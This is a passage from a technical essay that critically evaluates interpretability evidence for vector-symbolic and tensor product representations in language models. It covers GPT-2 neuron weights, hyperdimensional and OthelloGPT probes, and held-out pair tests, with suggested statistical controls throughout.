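A better measure would start near zero and rise as the model learns. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) uses such a measure. It takes the dot product of a neuron's weights with the vector for every word in the vocabulary, then computes the kurtosis of the results, which is high when a few words stand out far from the rest and zero when the results follow a bell curve. In OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the median kurtosis of the neurons' output weights was near zero before training and rose sharply early in training. So training does make neurons specific to small sets of words, in a newer and much larger model than GPT-2 small. But the paper did not test VSAs,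 and a neuron can be specific to a few words without bundling or binding anything.

### Rebuilding neurons from words

In their main experiment, Knittel and colleagues try to rebuild each neuron's input weights by adding up word embeddings. For each word, they first list the neurons whose weights have a reasonably high dot product with the word's vector, which gives each neuron a set of candidate words. They then go through each neuron's candidates from most to least similar, and add a word to the sum if it raises the sum's cosine with the neuron's weights. They discard any word whose own cosine with the neuron's weights is below 0.05, and any word whose own cosine is below 0.1 unless it raises the sum's cosine by more than 0.04.

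Each word counts once, with no weighting. With weights, a sum of enough nearly perpendicular vectors could reproduce any vector, so a good match would mean nothing.

In the first layer, the sums reach a cosine of at least 0.5 for over 80% of neurons and at least 0.3 for over 95%. These figures also count sums that include vectors from attention heads. The sum for neuron 186 begins with *remarked*, *commented*, *complained* and *said*, and reaches 0.63. The sum for neuron 192 begins with *being*, *Being*, *Having* and *be*, and reaches 0.65.

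A cosine of 0.5 between a neuron's weight vector and the sum is a looser match than it may sound. Only 25% of the vector's squared length lies along the sum, and the rest is perpendicular to it. At a cosine of 0.3, the share along the sum is 9%.

A second search covers the later layers, where neurons also receive the outputs of earlier layers. Its candidates include the word embeddings and the vectors that attention heads and MLP neurons use to write to the residual stream. Knittel and colleagues reach a cosine of at least 0.3 for 30–50% of neurons in the middle layers and for most neurons in the first and last layers. Most of the sums have up to 40 terms.

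### How well luck could do

Even when the sums are unweighted, the search has a lot of freedom. There are about 10¹⁴⁰ ways to choose 40 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, so almost any vector will resemble some of those sums by chance.

Statisticians face the same problem when they select a few variables from a large pool. In a genetics example from *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015), a standard method picked 25 of 47,292 measurements of gene activity in 90 people, and a formula using those 25 matched the activity of another gene with a correlation of 0.92. Fan and colleagues call this fit remarkable, then ask whether it is better than the best fit they could get by choosing 25 measurements if none of the 47,292 were related to that gene. They argue that a fit is hard to call impressive unless it beats at least 90% or 95% of such chance fits.

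Knittel and colleagues report no comparison of this kind. A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, shows why they need one. If 50,257 random vectors of 768 numbers, each of length 1, are compared with an unrelated random target, the cosine between the target and any one vector is typically about 0.036, positive or negative. But the search picks the best matches, and the best 40 have an average cosine of about 0.124 with the target.

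Now add up *k* vectors whose average cosine with the target is *c*. The dot product of their sum with the target is *kc*. The squared length of the sum is *k*, from the dot product of each vector with itself, plus *k*(*k* − 1) cross terms of about *c*² each, because all the chosen vectors lean slightly towards the target. The cosine between the sum and the target is therefore

*kc* / √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*c*²)

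For 40 vectors this is 4.96 / √(40 + 23.9), or 0.62.

| Random vectors in the sum | Their average cosine with the target | Cosine of the sum with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 140 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

The paper's thresholds would do little to prevent this. About 140 of the random vectors have a cosine above 0.1 with the target, so they would pass, and together they reach 0.80. On these assumptions, a search that found nothing real could match or beat the headline figures for the first layer.

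Small cosines occur by chance even more often. Knittel and colleagues describe neuron 12 in the first layer, whose list contains *CNN*, *NBC* and *TRUMP*. They find no later neuron that it strongly influences, but they notice a cosine of 0.07 with the token *Greenwald* and suggest that GPT-2 may have overfitted to news articles about the journalist Glenn Greenwald. About 1,300 of the 50,257 random vectors would have a cosine of 0.07 or more with any given target.

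### Why the real figure must be lower

The calculation gives a cosine of about 0.31 for five random vectors, but 50–70% of GPT-2's middle-layer neurons score below 0.3 even with tens of thousands of candidates. The calculation therefore can't be right for the actual search.

One likely reason is that the search looks up the most similar neurons for each word, not the most similar words for each neuron. A neuron that is rarely or never among the closest to a word gets few candidates or none, even if 40 words match it fairly well.

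Another reason is that real embeddings are not independent. Words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors, and adding similar vectors makes the sum longer without bringing it much closer to the target. If the 40 chosen words had an average cosine of 0.25 with each other, the cross terms in the formula would average 0.25 instead of about 0.015, and the sum's cosine with the target would fall from 0.62 to 0.24. How far this lowers the chance score depends on how often the greedy search avoids near-duplicates, which can only be determined by running the search.

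This makes the middle layers a rough control for the first layer. Middle-layer neurons had at least as many candidates to draw on, so they should have scored about as well if luck alone produced the first-layer scores, but they scored far worse. The control is rough because middle-layer weights might overlap less with the directions of word embeddings than a truly random target would. Still, I read the gap as a sign that much of the first-layer match is real.

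Bundles are least surprising in the first MLP. Its input consists of the current word's embedding, a vector for the word's position and whatever the first attention layer added, so a neuron there can hardly do anything useful without responding to some set of words. Bundles are similarly unsurprising in the last layer, which raises or lowers the scores of possible next words. The claim that the whole model passes information through bundles therefore depends on the middle layers, where the evidence is weakest.

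### Results that are harder to get by luck

Some individual matches are far too close to be chance. Neuron 2537 in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) has input weights that match the negated outputs of two layer 0 neurons with a cosine of 0.91. It seems to fire when those two are silent. A two-vector match would reach about 0.21 by chance. If the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, at least one must have a cosine of 0.64 or more with the target, nearly 18 times the typical chance value for a single vector. Another neuron in layer 1 matches three attention vectors, one added and two subtracted, with a cosine of 0.72.

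The cosines could be high only because one or two of the 768 numbers are far larger than the rest in all of these vectors. Removing the largest few numbers and recomputing the cosines would test this in minutes. If the matches survive, they show that some neurons read what particular earlier neurons and heads write. Any account in which parts of a network communicate through directions in the stream would predict the same, whether or not it involves VSAs.

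The word lists are also hard to explain by chance if their words are related. If the embeddings were independent random vectors, each list would be a jumble, but neuron 186 gets a list of verbs for speaking. With real embeddings, even a random target would give partly coherent lists, because a target near *said* will tend to be near *remarked* too. But adding similar words improves the match slowly. If 40 words had an average cosine of 0.25 with each other, their average cosine with the neuron would have to be about 0.33, nine times the typical chance value, for their sum to reach a cosine of 0.63 with it. A list that is both coherent and a close match is therefore good evidence of something learned. Neuron 12's list is less persuasive, since it also contains *Cold* and *lying*.

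Knittel and colleagues compare their lists for two first-layer neurons with the entries on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of what makes neurons fire. The list for neuron 1844 contains mostly male first names, with a cosine of 0.69, and Neuronpedia describes the neuron as responding to first names. The list for neuron 20 contains words connected with maintaining things, plus some odd ones such as *Storage*, with a cosine of 0.73, and Neuronpedia describes the neuron as responding to verbs for maintaining or keeping. This agreement is stronger evidence than the cosines because Neuronpedia's descriptions don't come from the weight search. Agreement across a random sample of neurons would be stronger evidence still.

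### One neuron set to zero

The study contains one intervention. Knittel and colleagues match output weights to input weights to trace a small circuit that seems to make the word *to* more likely after certain other words. One neuron in the first layer responds to forms of *bring* and another to words like *relating* and *relation*. Neuron 1321 in layer 7 seems to act like an OR, responding to words from either set. Its output resembles both the vector for *to* and the input weights of a neuron in the last layer that also boosts *to*.

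Forcing the output of neuron 1321 to zero lowered the model's score for *to* after "In relation" but not after "I was listening". The second prompt is a sensible control because *to* is a natural next word there too, but *listening* is not among the words the circuit should respond to.

This is the only place where the paper uses the weights to make a prediction about behaviour that could have failed. The test is very small. The paper does not report the size of the drop, and if each neuron's effect on each prompt were a coin toss, one neuron in four would lower the score after the first prompt and not after the second. Zeroing each of the other neurons in layer 7 in turn would show how unusual neuron 1321 is.

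If neuron 1321 computes an OR, zeroing it should also lower the score for *to* after *bring*. Zeroing the first-layer neuron for *relation* should reduce neuron 1321's activation after *relation* but leave it unchanged after *bring*. Without results like these, the experiment shows at most that neuron 1321 helps to predict *to* in one context.

Knittel and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the findings preliminary, note that they studied only GPT-2 small, and ask for experiments on related and more recent models. They also say that their greedy search assumes individual neurons and attention dimensions are at least somewhat specialised, and they warn that the vectors they find may not correspond to anything a person could interpret.

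### The missing runs

The easiest control is to repeat the whole search on untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains how to score the comparison. (The title alludes to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon.) The researcher applies the same method to a number of randomised networks and counts how many score at least as well as the real one. The *p*-value is that count plus one, divided by the number of randomised networks plus one. For example, if none of 99 untrained copies of GPT-2 reached the real model's share of first-layer neurons above 0.5, the *p*-value would be 0.01.

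Untrained copies of GPT-2 are a lenient comparison, because their embeddings are also random and have no clusters of related words. A fairer control would keep GPT-2's real embeddings and shuffle the numbers within each neuron's weight vector. An even stricter control would pair GPT-2's embeddings with the neurons of a second copy trained from a different random start. The embeddings and neurons would then both have the statistics of a trained model, but there would be little reason for them to match.

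If the real scores beat these controls, the next test is whether the word lists predict how the neurons respond to new text. Avrahamy and colleagues ran such a test on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their method, ROTATE, breaks a neuron's weights into several directions, each with its own set of prominent words. A language model then describes each direction and writes 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that don't. A description passes if the neuron fires significantly more strongly on the sentences that fit. In the four layers of the main test, 46–71% of ROTATE's descriptions passed, against a chance level of 17–25%.

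They also tried a method closer to the GPT-2 search, listing the 50 words nearest to a neuron's weights, then the next 50, and so on. Only 10% of the resulting descriptions passed, which is below chance. In a further test, a judge picked the right description out of five for a given input only 4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The comparison covered just 20 neurons in Gemma, none in the first layer, and the later lists may have lowered the average. Even so, the results suggest that the words nearest to a neuron's weights may be a poor guide to what makes it fire.

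In GPT-2's first layer, a test on new text needs a comparison because it would otherwise be too easy to pass. The word's embedding is part of the neuron's input there, so words close to the weights will tend to make the neuron fire whether or not the weights are a bundle. Under the bundle account, a neuron that is an OR over 40 equally weighted words should respond about equally to each of them, and other words should have little effect. A neuron that responds strongly to *said* and progressively less to 40 other verbs would fit a weighted sum better.

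A more demanding test would replace the input weights of every first-layer neuron with that neuron's bundle, scaled to the same length as the weights, and measure how much worse GPT-2 becomes at predicting text. The right comparison is with random vectors that have the same cosine to the original weights. If the model predicts no better with the bundles than with those random vectors, the bundles capture nothing especially important for its predictions.

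All of these runs concern bundling. A sum of word embeddings has no roles in it, and the linear representation hypothesis predicts such sums just as well as a VSA does. The matches with attention vectors come closer to binding, but they only show which heads a neuron reads from, not which word it responds to in which role. To look for binding, one could pass each word's embedding through the value and output matrices of a single head. The result is the vector the head would write for that word, which in this account is the word bound to the head's role. One could then try to rebuild the weights of later neurons from these bound vectors instead of the plain embeddings. If heads bind, the bound vectors should match better than the plain embeddings, and better than the same words passed through the matrices of a different head.

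## Reading bound structure out of activations with probes

To study what a model stores when it reads a particular sentence, researchers record its activations and train a small model, called a probe, to read information from them. The weights alone reveal little about this. To look for the subject of a sentence, for example, researchers label thousands of sentences with their subjects, run the model on them, train the probe to predict the labels from the activations, and score it on sentences left out of training.

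### What a successful probe shows

A good score shows that a probe can recover the information from the activations, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use. Activations also contain any information that can be computed from what the network stores. If a vector stores a list of letters, a probe can recover the number of vowels, although the network does not need that number to reverse the list.

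A good score also doesn't show which format the activations use. A linear probe consists of dot products, as unbinding from a TPR does, so a probe for the subject of a sentence could learn the unbinding vector. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes linear probes as unbindings of different roles. But the same probe could also succeed on a row of slots, or on a sum of memorised vectors with one for each noun in each role.

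The probe may also have learned the task by itself. If the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

### Controls for the probe's own learning

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks as a remedy. They started with a standard task, labelling each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech, and made a control version that gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its score on the standard task minus its score on the control task.

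They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, while an MLP probe with 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The MLP's selectivity is only 4.5 points, against 26.0 for the linear probe, so its nearly identical score on the real labels is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the MLP to 10 neurons barely changed that score and raised its selectivity to 16.6 points.

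Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they are quite unlike linguistic tasks, because the ideal solver of a control task is a pure memoriser. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels ranked worst by selectivity but best on the paper's other tests. The random labels depend only on the word's identity, which the activations usually contain, so a high control score need not come from the probe's own capacity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, instead of accuracy. This measure penalises complicated probes.

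Researchers still use control tasks, but they now tend to design them to rule out a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe predicts whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat this control. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average margin was 0.28 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

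*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses shuffled labels, a random projection of the activations down to 64 numbers, and a classifier that sees only the words of the text. It also tests the probes on whole types of scenario held out of training. The probes clearly beat the shuffled labels but did not beat the text-only classifier for every model and layer. The text-only comparison matters because a probe that does no better than that classifier does not show that the model worked anything out.

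None of these controls tests whether the network uses the information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) cites amnesic probing, which does test this by removing the information about a property and measuring the effect on behaviour. It also notes that recent work combines readout with interventions.

### Translating activations into a vector-symbolic code

Ordinary probes predict a label. For *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues trained a probe to predict an entire VSA vector, which they could then unbind. Their material was 114,099 analogies such as "Denmark:krone = Mexico:peso", and the procedure has six steps:

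1. Give each of the 2,996 concepts in the analogies a random vector of 4,096 numbers, all +1 or −1.
2. Write a code for each analogy. Multiply *Denmark* by *krone* number by number, multiply *Mexico* by *peso*, add the two products, and keep only the sign of each number.
3. Run a language model on the analogy without its last word, and record the residual stream at the final colon in every layer from the middle of the model to the end.
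4. Group these layers into five clusters of similar vectors, average each cluster and add up the averages. The result is a single vector as wide as the stream.
5. Train an encoder, an MLP with 55 to 71 million parameters, to turn this vector into the code from step 2.
6. Multiply the encoder's output by *Mexico* and compare the result with the vectors for all 2,996 concepts. A concept counts as present if its cosine is above 0.1.

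They did this for six models, from GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) to Llama 4 Scout (109 billion). On analogies outside the training set, the encoder's output had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.89 with the correct code, and 92–94% of its numbers had the right sign.

These figures have a high baseline. When Bronzini and colleagues fed the encoder scrambled activations, it produced nearly the same number everywhere, close to −1, and still reached a cosine of about 0.5. This is probably because of how ties are handled. The sum of two products is 0 wherever one product has +1 and the other has −1, which happens in about half of the places. If the software turns every 0 into −1, about three quarters of each code is −1s. A vector of only −1s would then have a cosine of 0.5 with the code and get 75% of the signs right, without any information about the analogy.

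For the main test, they reworded the analogies in the form "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to" and read the activations at the last word. The missing word was the top concept in 83% of cases on average, ranging from 69% for GPT-2 medium to 89% for Llama 3.1 8B. The average was 8% with scrambled activations and 10% with unrelated concepts as cues. A more familiar method, which converts the stream in the middle and later layers directly into next-word predictions, found the missing word in 54% of cases.

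Random noise is not a concern at these sizes, because an absent concept typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with the unbound vector, a sixth of the threshold. The scoring slightly favours success, because Bronzini and colleagues tried several cues for each analogy and chose among them by comparing the results with a short list of concepts that included the right answer.

### How much the target space supplies

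The encoder's output has VSA structure because its designers trained it to, so the experiment cannot show whether the activations already had similar structure. Even if the activations were only a sum of one direction for *Mexico* and another for *peso*, a nonlinear encoder of this size could detect the two words and multiply their vectors itself.

The encoder might not even need *peso*. The product of two random vectors looks like a third random vector, nearly perpendicular to both, so the code for *Mexico* bound to *peso* is in effect an arbitrary vector for that pair. The encoder could learn to produce that vector whenever it detects *Mexico* and a question about currencies. The reworded analogies contain the same word pairs as the training texts, so an encoder that had memorised the pairs would do well on the analogies whether or not the language model represented the answer.

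Llama 4 Scout's most likely next word was correct in only 8% of cases, largely because the model tended to predict a blank space, yet the probe found the missing word in 87%. In nearly half of the analogies, the right word was not among the model's top five predictions, but the probe still extracted both that word and its partner in 70% of these. Bronzini and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's final state encodes the answer although the model fails to output it, but memorisation by the encoder would produce the same result.

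They report traces of memorisation. In about 2% of cases, the probe paired a word with a partner from the wrong kind of analogy, which is like giving *English* as the capital of Australia. They attribute these errors to memorised pairs and stress that they are rare. But memorised pairs would usually give the right answer, so the rate of these errors is a poor guide to how much the encoder memorised.

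The failures are suggestive too. The probe often found no concept at all, and how often depended on the type of analogy:

| Type of analogy | Share of the corpus | No concept found (average of Llama 4 Scout and OLMo-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology (*agree*, *agreement*) | 30% | 1.0% |
| Verb and noun forms (*seeing*, *saw*) | 27% | 1.9% |
| Facts (*Euclid*, *Greek*) | 17% | 5.3% |
| Semantic relations (*Croatia*, *Croatian*) | 15% | 7.0% |
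| Mathematics (80, 160) | 6% | 89.5% |
| Semantic hierarchies (*limousine*, *car*) | 5% | 34.8% |

Bronzini and colleagues suggest that mathematics and hierarchies require more abstract reasoning from the language model. But the encoder also saw these two types least often, and among the other four, failures are more common for types that make up less of the corpus. Training the encoder on equal numbers of each type would help separate the two explanations.

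The two baselines resemble Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, but they test an already trained encoder on broken inputs or irrelevant cues. They therefore show only that the encoder's output depends on the activations and the cue. A control task in the original sense would assign each word a fixed random partner, such as *giraffe* for *Mexico*, and train a new encoder on those codes. If the new encoder retrieved *giraffe* almost as often as the original retrieves *peso*, the 83% would mostly reflect the encoder's ability to memorize pairs.

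A second part of the study applies the method to question answering, where the training codes are plain sums of the concepts in the question and the answer. These codes contain no binding, so this part gives no evidence for or against it. The main design also translates only from activations to codes, so it cannot test whether the model uses what the probe finds. Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and separately tried a two-way version that steers the model's text.

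### Factorising the Othello probes

A probe can also test for a TPR without fixing the vectors in advance. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) do this in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* with OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from 20 million game transcripts. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. The transcripts list only the moves, such as D3 and E3, and contain no description of the board.

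In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes can read the board from the model's activations, provided that each square is labelled as the current player's, the opponent's or empty. Lee and colleagues call these three labels colours. With three directions for each of 64 squares, the probes have 192 directions of 512 numbers each. Nothing in the probes' design connects the direction for "D3 is empty" with the one for "D4 is empty" or "D3 is the opponent's".

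The TPR probe connects them. It has three parts:

- An embedding for each of the 64 squares, which are the roles.
- An embedding for each of the three colours, which are the fillers.
- A linear map that turns the model's activations into a grid, which Lee and colleagues call the binding matrix.

To score the claim that D3 is empty, the probe takes the tensor product of the embeddings for *D3* and *empty*, multiplies each entry by the matching entry in the grid, and adds up the results. For each square, the probe picks the colour with the highest of the three scores. Training adjusts all three parts together, so the same embedding for *empty* has to work on all 64 squares, and the same embedding for *D3* for all three colours.

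### Accuracy and size

The TPR probe uses 52 numbers for each square and 2 for each colour, which gives it 56,582 parameters, 58% of the 98,304 in the separate linear probes. Both kinds of probe read the board from layer 7 with 99% accuracy.

Part of this saving comes from the linear probes having more parameters than they need. A choice among three colours depends only on the differences between their scores, so two directions per square are enough, for a total of 65,536 parameters. The TPR probe has 14% fewer than that.

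The factorisation also stops being a restriction once the square embeddings have 64 numbers, because each square can then have its own number and the probe can reproduce any set of linear probes exactly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and use smaller embeddings for most of their analysis. A variant with separate embeddings for the board's eight rows and eight columns, each eight numbers long, can also reproduce any set of linear probes, so its high accuracy is no evidence of extra structure. With 56 numbers per square, the TPR probe cannot in general reproduce them exactly, but the directions it implies still closely match the independently trained linear probes.

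Perhaps the linear probes are just easy to compress. To check, Lee and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard method for approximating a matrix with fewer directions:

| Probe | Directions it reads | Adjustable numbers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate linear probes | 192, of which 128 are needed | 98,304 | 99% |
| TPR probe | 104 | 56,582 | 99% |
| Linear probes compressed to 80 directions | 80 | 56,320 | 85% |
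| Linear probes compressed to 120 directions | 120 | 84,480 | 99% |

The TPR probe clearly outperforms the compressed probe at equal size, but the comparison favours it in two ways. Its embeddings use so few parameters that it can read 104 directions, while the compressed probe reads 80. It was also trained for accuracy, whereas the compression only approximates the original weights as closely as possible. A linear probe trained from scratch with 104 shared directions would be a fairer comparison.

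Another control weakens the argument from accuracy more seriously. Lee and colleagues replaced OthelloGPT's activations with artificial ones. They gave every combination of a square and a colour its own random vector and represented a board as the sum of 64 of these vectors. The artificial code therefore has no vector for *D3* that is shared across colours, and no vector for *empty* that is shared across squares. A TPR probe, apparently of the same size, read this code with 99% accuracy too. So a probe with 52 numbers per square can succeed on a code made of separate vectors for each combination, and its success on OthelloGPT doesn't show that the model's code is any different.

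### A map of the board

The stronger evidence is in the learned square embeddings. Nobody gave the probe any information about which squares are next to each other, yet about 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's embedding belong to squares that touch it on the board. Most of the rest lie on the same row, column or diagonal. Lee and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in similarity between pairs of squares one can predict from their distance in rows and columns:

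- 54% for the probe on OthelloGPT;
- 24% for the probe on the random codes;
- 3% for a probe on boards with random, independent colours.

The 24% is a useful null baseline that comes from the games. Neighbouring squares tend to fill up together, and a probe can use that pattern even when the code has no geometry. The gap between 24% and 54% therefore reflects something in OthelloGPT's activations.

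It is less certain what this map of the board reflects because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a TPR factorisation is not unique, so the similarities between squares can change without changing the probe's answers. The comparison with other probes trained in the same way reduces this worry but does not remove it. In the variant with eight numbers for each row, enough to give every row its own axis, the row embeddings were almost perpendicular, with no sign that neighbouring rows are similar. The map may therefore emerge only when the probe has too few dimensions to keep the squares from overlapping. Measuring the similarities between the original linear directions for neighbouring squares would show whether the geometry was there before the factorisation.

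Lee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses what the probe reads. They changed the contents of an occupied square by swapping one square-colour product in the grid for another and translating the difference back into activations. OthelloGPT then predicted the legal moves for the altered board with almost no errors. Edits to several squares at once worked equally well. They tried edit strengths from 0.25 to 2.5 for every test case, which makes the test lenient. The edits show that the model's moves depend on the represented board. But edits with the ordinary linear probes worked just as well, so the result gives no reason to prefer the TPR description over a set of unconnected directions. Lee and colleagues say they are not claiming that OthelloGPT performs tensor products or uses separate subspaces for squares and colours.

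### Linear maps and flexible encoders

The two probes differ mainly in how much they can compute beyond what is already in the activations. The Othello probe's grid is a linear function of the activations, so the probe cannot detect a square and a colour separately and then multiply them. Its embeddings can take whatever values fit the model, so their resemblance to the board is informative. The hyperdimensional encoder is nonlinear, has about a thousand times as many trainable parameters, and is trained to match random vectors that its designers chose before looking at the model.

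If the 192 Othello directions had nothing in common, a factorised probe with small enough embeddings would read the board badly, so a good result from such a probe would be evidence of shared structure. At 52 numbers per square, the embeddings are too large for this test, because the probe also succeeds on random codes. A more useful experiment would shrink them until the probe fails on random codes, then check whether it still works on OthelloGPT. The encoder could score well without any shared structure by learning an arbitrary code for each pair in its training texts, so its high score is weaker evidence about the format of the activations.

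A harder test of both probes would use pairs left out of their training data. Lee and colleagues could train theirs on boards with no opponent's disc on E7. A separate linear probe for E7 could not then learn the direction for that pair, while a tightly factorised probe could compute it from the embeddings for *E7* and *opponent*. Bronzini and colleagues could remove the pair of *Mexico* and *peso* from the training texts but keep both words in other pairs. The encoder would then produce the product of *Mexico* and *peso* only if it had learned to bind, rather than memorised a list of pairs.

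## Predicting combinations left out of the fit

McCoy and colleagues ran a test of this kind on DISCOVER, their method for fitting a TPR to a network's vectors. They left certain pairs, such as C in third place, out of the fitting data, then used the fitted TPR to compute encodings for lists that contained those pairs. The networks had been trained on every pair, so the test does not directly measure how they handle new material.

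### What is new about the new data

The table ranks held-out tests, from those that a false account could most easily pass to those it would find hardest.

| What is new | What a pass counts against | Who has done it for TPRs or VSAs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, made of familiar pairs | Memorised inputs | Most of the studies, as a matter of routine |
| Role-filler pairs | A separate, unrelated vector for each pair | McCoy and colleagues; *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, in an exploratory experiment |
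| Types of input, such as longer lists | A formula that holds for one template only | *Hyperdimensional Probe*, in a mild form: reworded analogies with the same word pairs |
| The layer or model, with the fitted vectors carried over | A formula tailored to one set of activations | None of the studies covered so far |
| Any of these, with the prediction registered in advance | Roles or settings that the analyst adjusted after seeing results | None of the studies covered so far |

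DISCOVER with bidirectional roles makes no prediction for lists longer than those used in the fit. A letter's distances from the two ends together determine the length of the list, so every letter in a seven-letter list has a role that never occurs in shorter lists. A formula fitted only to shorter lists has no vectors for those roles. It could make a prediction if each role were a combination of a left-hand and a right-hand position.

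McCoy and colleagues applied DISCOVER to many layers and models, but they fitted its parameters afresh each time, so only the kinds of role carried over. A stricter test would keep the filler and role vectors from one layer and refit only *W* and *b* for the next.

### Why familiar pairs are not enough

A systematic code computes the vector for cats-as-subject from a vector for *cats* and a vector for *subject*. In an atomic code, the vector for cats-as-subject is unrelated to the one for cats-as-object. Both codes distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats".

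Suppose, to keep things simple, that every vector is a single number, that binding is ordinary multiplication, and that an analyst knows three of the four pairs:

| | subject | object |
|---|---|---|
| cats | 6 | 12 |
| dogs | 10 | ? |

In a systematic code, the object column is twice the subject column, so the missing number must be 20, whereas in an atomic code it could be anything. Both codes fit the three known numbers perfectly, and more sentences built from the same three pairs would not help choose between them.

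Longer filler vectors require more known combinations. For a given role, binding amounts to multiplying the filler's vector by a matrix. If filler vectors have 20 numbers, as in DISCOVER's fits to the letter networks, 20 linearly independent fillers in that role are enough to determine the matrix. We can then apply the matrix to a filler that the fit included only in other roles.

Some tests appear to measure generalisation but use only familiar pairs. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* reports one such test on recurrent networks that copy or reverse lists of six numbers. In a shortened version of its example, the encoding of 2 1 7, minus that of 3 1 0, plus that of 3 5 0, should give the encoding of 2 5 7. The encoding nearest to the result was the correct one 99.2% of the time. The calculation replaces 1 with 5 in second place, and both of these number-position pairs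 occur in the lists that supply the vectors. An atomic code would therefore also pass this test, as one passed the probe used by Lee and colleagues.

McCoy and colleagues confirmed this weakness in their own method, DISCOVER, on networks they had built by hand with one code or the other. DISCOVER fitted both kinds well but predicted unseen pairs only for the systematic networks.

### Which pairs they withheld

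For the letter networks, McCoy and colleagues kept A out of first place, B out of second, and so on up to F out of sixth. They also kept these letters out of the matching places counted from the right, so C was never fourth from the end. Without this second rule, examples with C in a neighbouring role could have revealed part of the answer. The rules exclude 36 of the 546 possible pairs, or about 7%. Each place in a six-letter list can still hold 25 of the 26 letters, which leaves plenty of data for fitting the formula.

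The second set of experiments used the vector that a language model computes at the full stop after a list or sentence. A separately trained network, which McCoy and colleagues call a period-unpacking model, reads the words back from this vector. Each list had five nouns from a vocabulary of 300, with 20 of those nouns left out of each position. Every sentence had the form "the NOUN VERBED the NOUN, and the NOUN VERBED the NOUN", with ten nouns left out of each noun position.

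The third set used GPT-OSS on arithmetic, syllogisms, short programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. Here DISCOVER replaced the model's vectors for the varying part of the prompt at every layer, and the test was whether GPT-OSS still gave the right answer.

Most of these inputs followed rigid templates. If sentences varied freely, *doctor* might never be the subject but might still appear in a phrase after the subject, in a position that subjects sometimes occupy. A model that encodes word order as well as grammar would then represent the two cases similarly, so the left-out pair would not be entirely new. Fixed templates prevent this, but they also limit the test to new pairs in sentence types already used in the fit.

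### The score that elimination could reach

McCoy and colleagues compare their scores with a deliberately generous baseline. Suppose a network that copies lists is given A M C D Q W, where A, C and D are in positions they never occupied in the data used to fit the formula. The baseline assumes that M, Q and W are placed correctly, because their pairings with those positions are familiar. Without systematic binding, the best option for the other three letters is to fill the remaining gaps at random. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to do this, so the chance of getting the whole list right is 1/6. For *n* unseen pairs it is 1/*n*!, which is 1/2 for two pairs, 1/24 for four and 1/120 for five.

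The baseline is generous because it assumes the leftover letters are known. An atomic code has no usable vector for an unseen pair, so the formula would usually not even identify the missing letter. A solver with a list of the withheld pairs could do better than 1/*n*!, since each letter is missing from only one place, but the network's decoder has no such list.

With one unseen pair the baseline is 1, because one letter can fill one gap in only one way. Even a perfect score can't beat that baseline, so only results with several unseen pairs are informative. McCoy and colleagues count a result as evidence of systematic binding if it beats the baseline for any number of unseen pairs, which would be too lenient if the margins were small.

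### A penalty on spare dimensions

For this test, McCoy and colleagues changed how they fit DISCOVER. If every filler and role has its own dimension, the formula reduces to a list of separate pair vectors. Short vectors would prevent this but might have too few dimensions to match the network. They therefore kept the vectors long and added a penalty, called L₂,₁ regularisation, for each dimension in use.

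For each dimension, the penalty squares the values of all the fillers, adds the squares and takes the square root. It then sums the results over dimensions, and does the same for roles. Suppose that two fillers have vectors of length 3 and 4. If they lie along separate dimensions, the penalty is 3 + 4 = 7. If they share a dimension, it is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The penalty therefore favors fits that describe many fillers with few dimensions. The stated penalty leaves out *W*, so in principle training could lower it without using fewer dimensions, by shrinking all the filler and role vectors and enlarging *W* to compensate. The penalty works only if training does not do this.

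A setting called λ controls the strength of the penalty, and McCoy and colleagues did tune it on withheld pairs. They used different pairs for tuning and for the final test. In the letter networks, the pairs with B and E served for tuning, and those with A, C, D and F for testing. The paper presents the final scores as graphs, but it lists the scores on the tuning pairs, which may flatter the method slightly:

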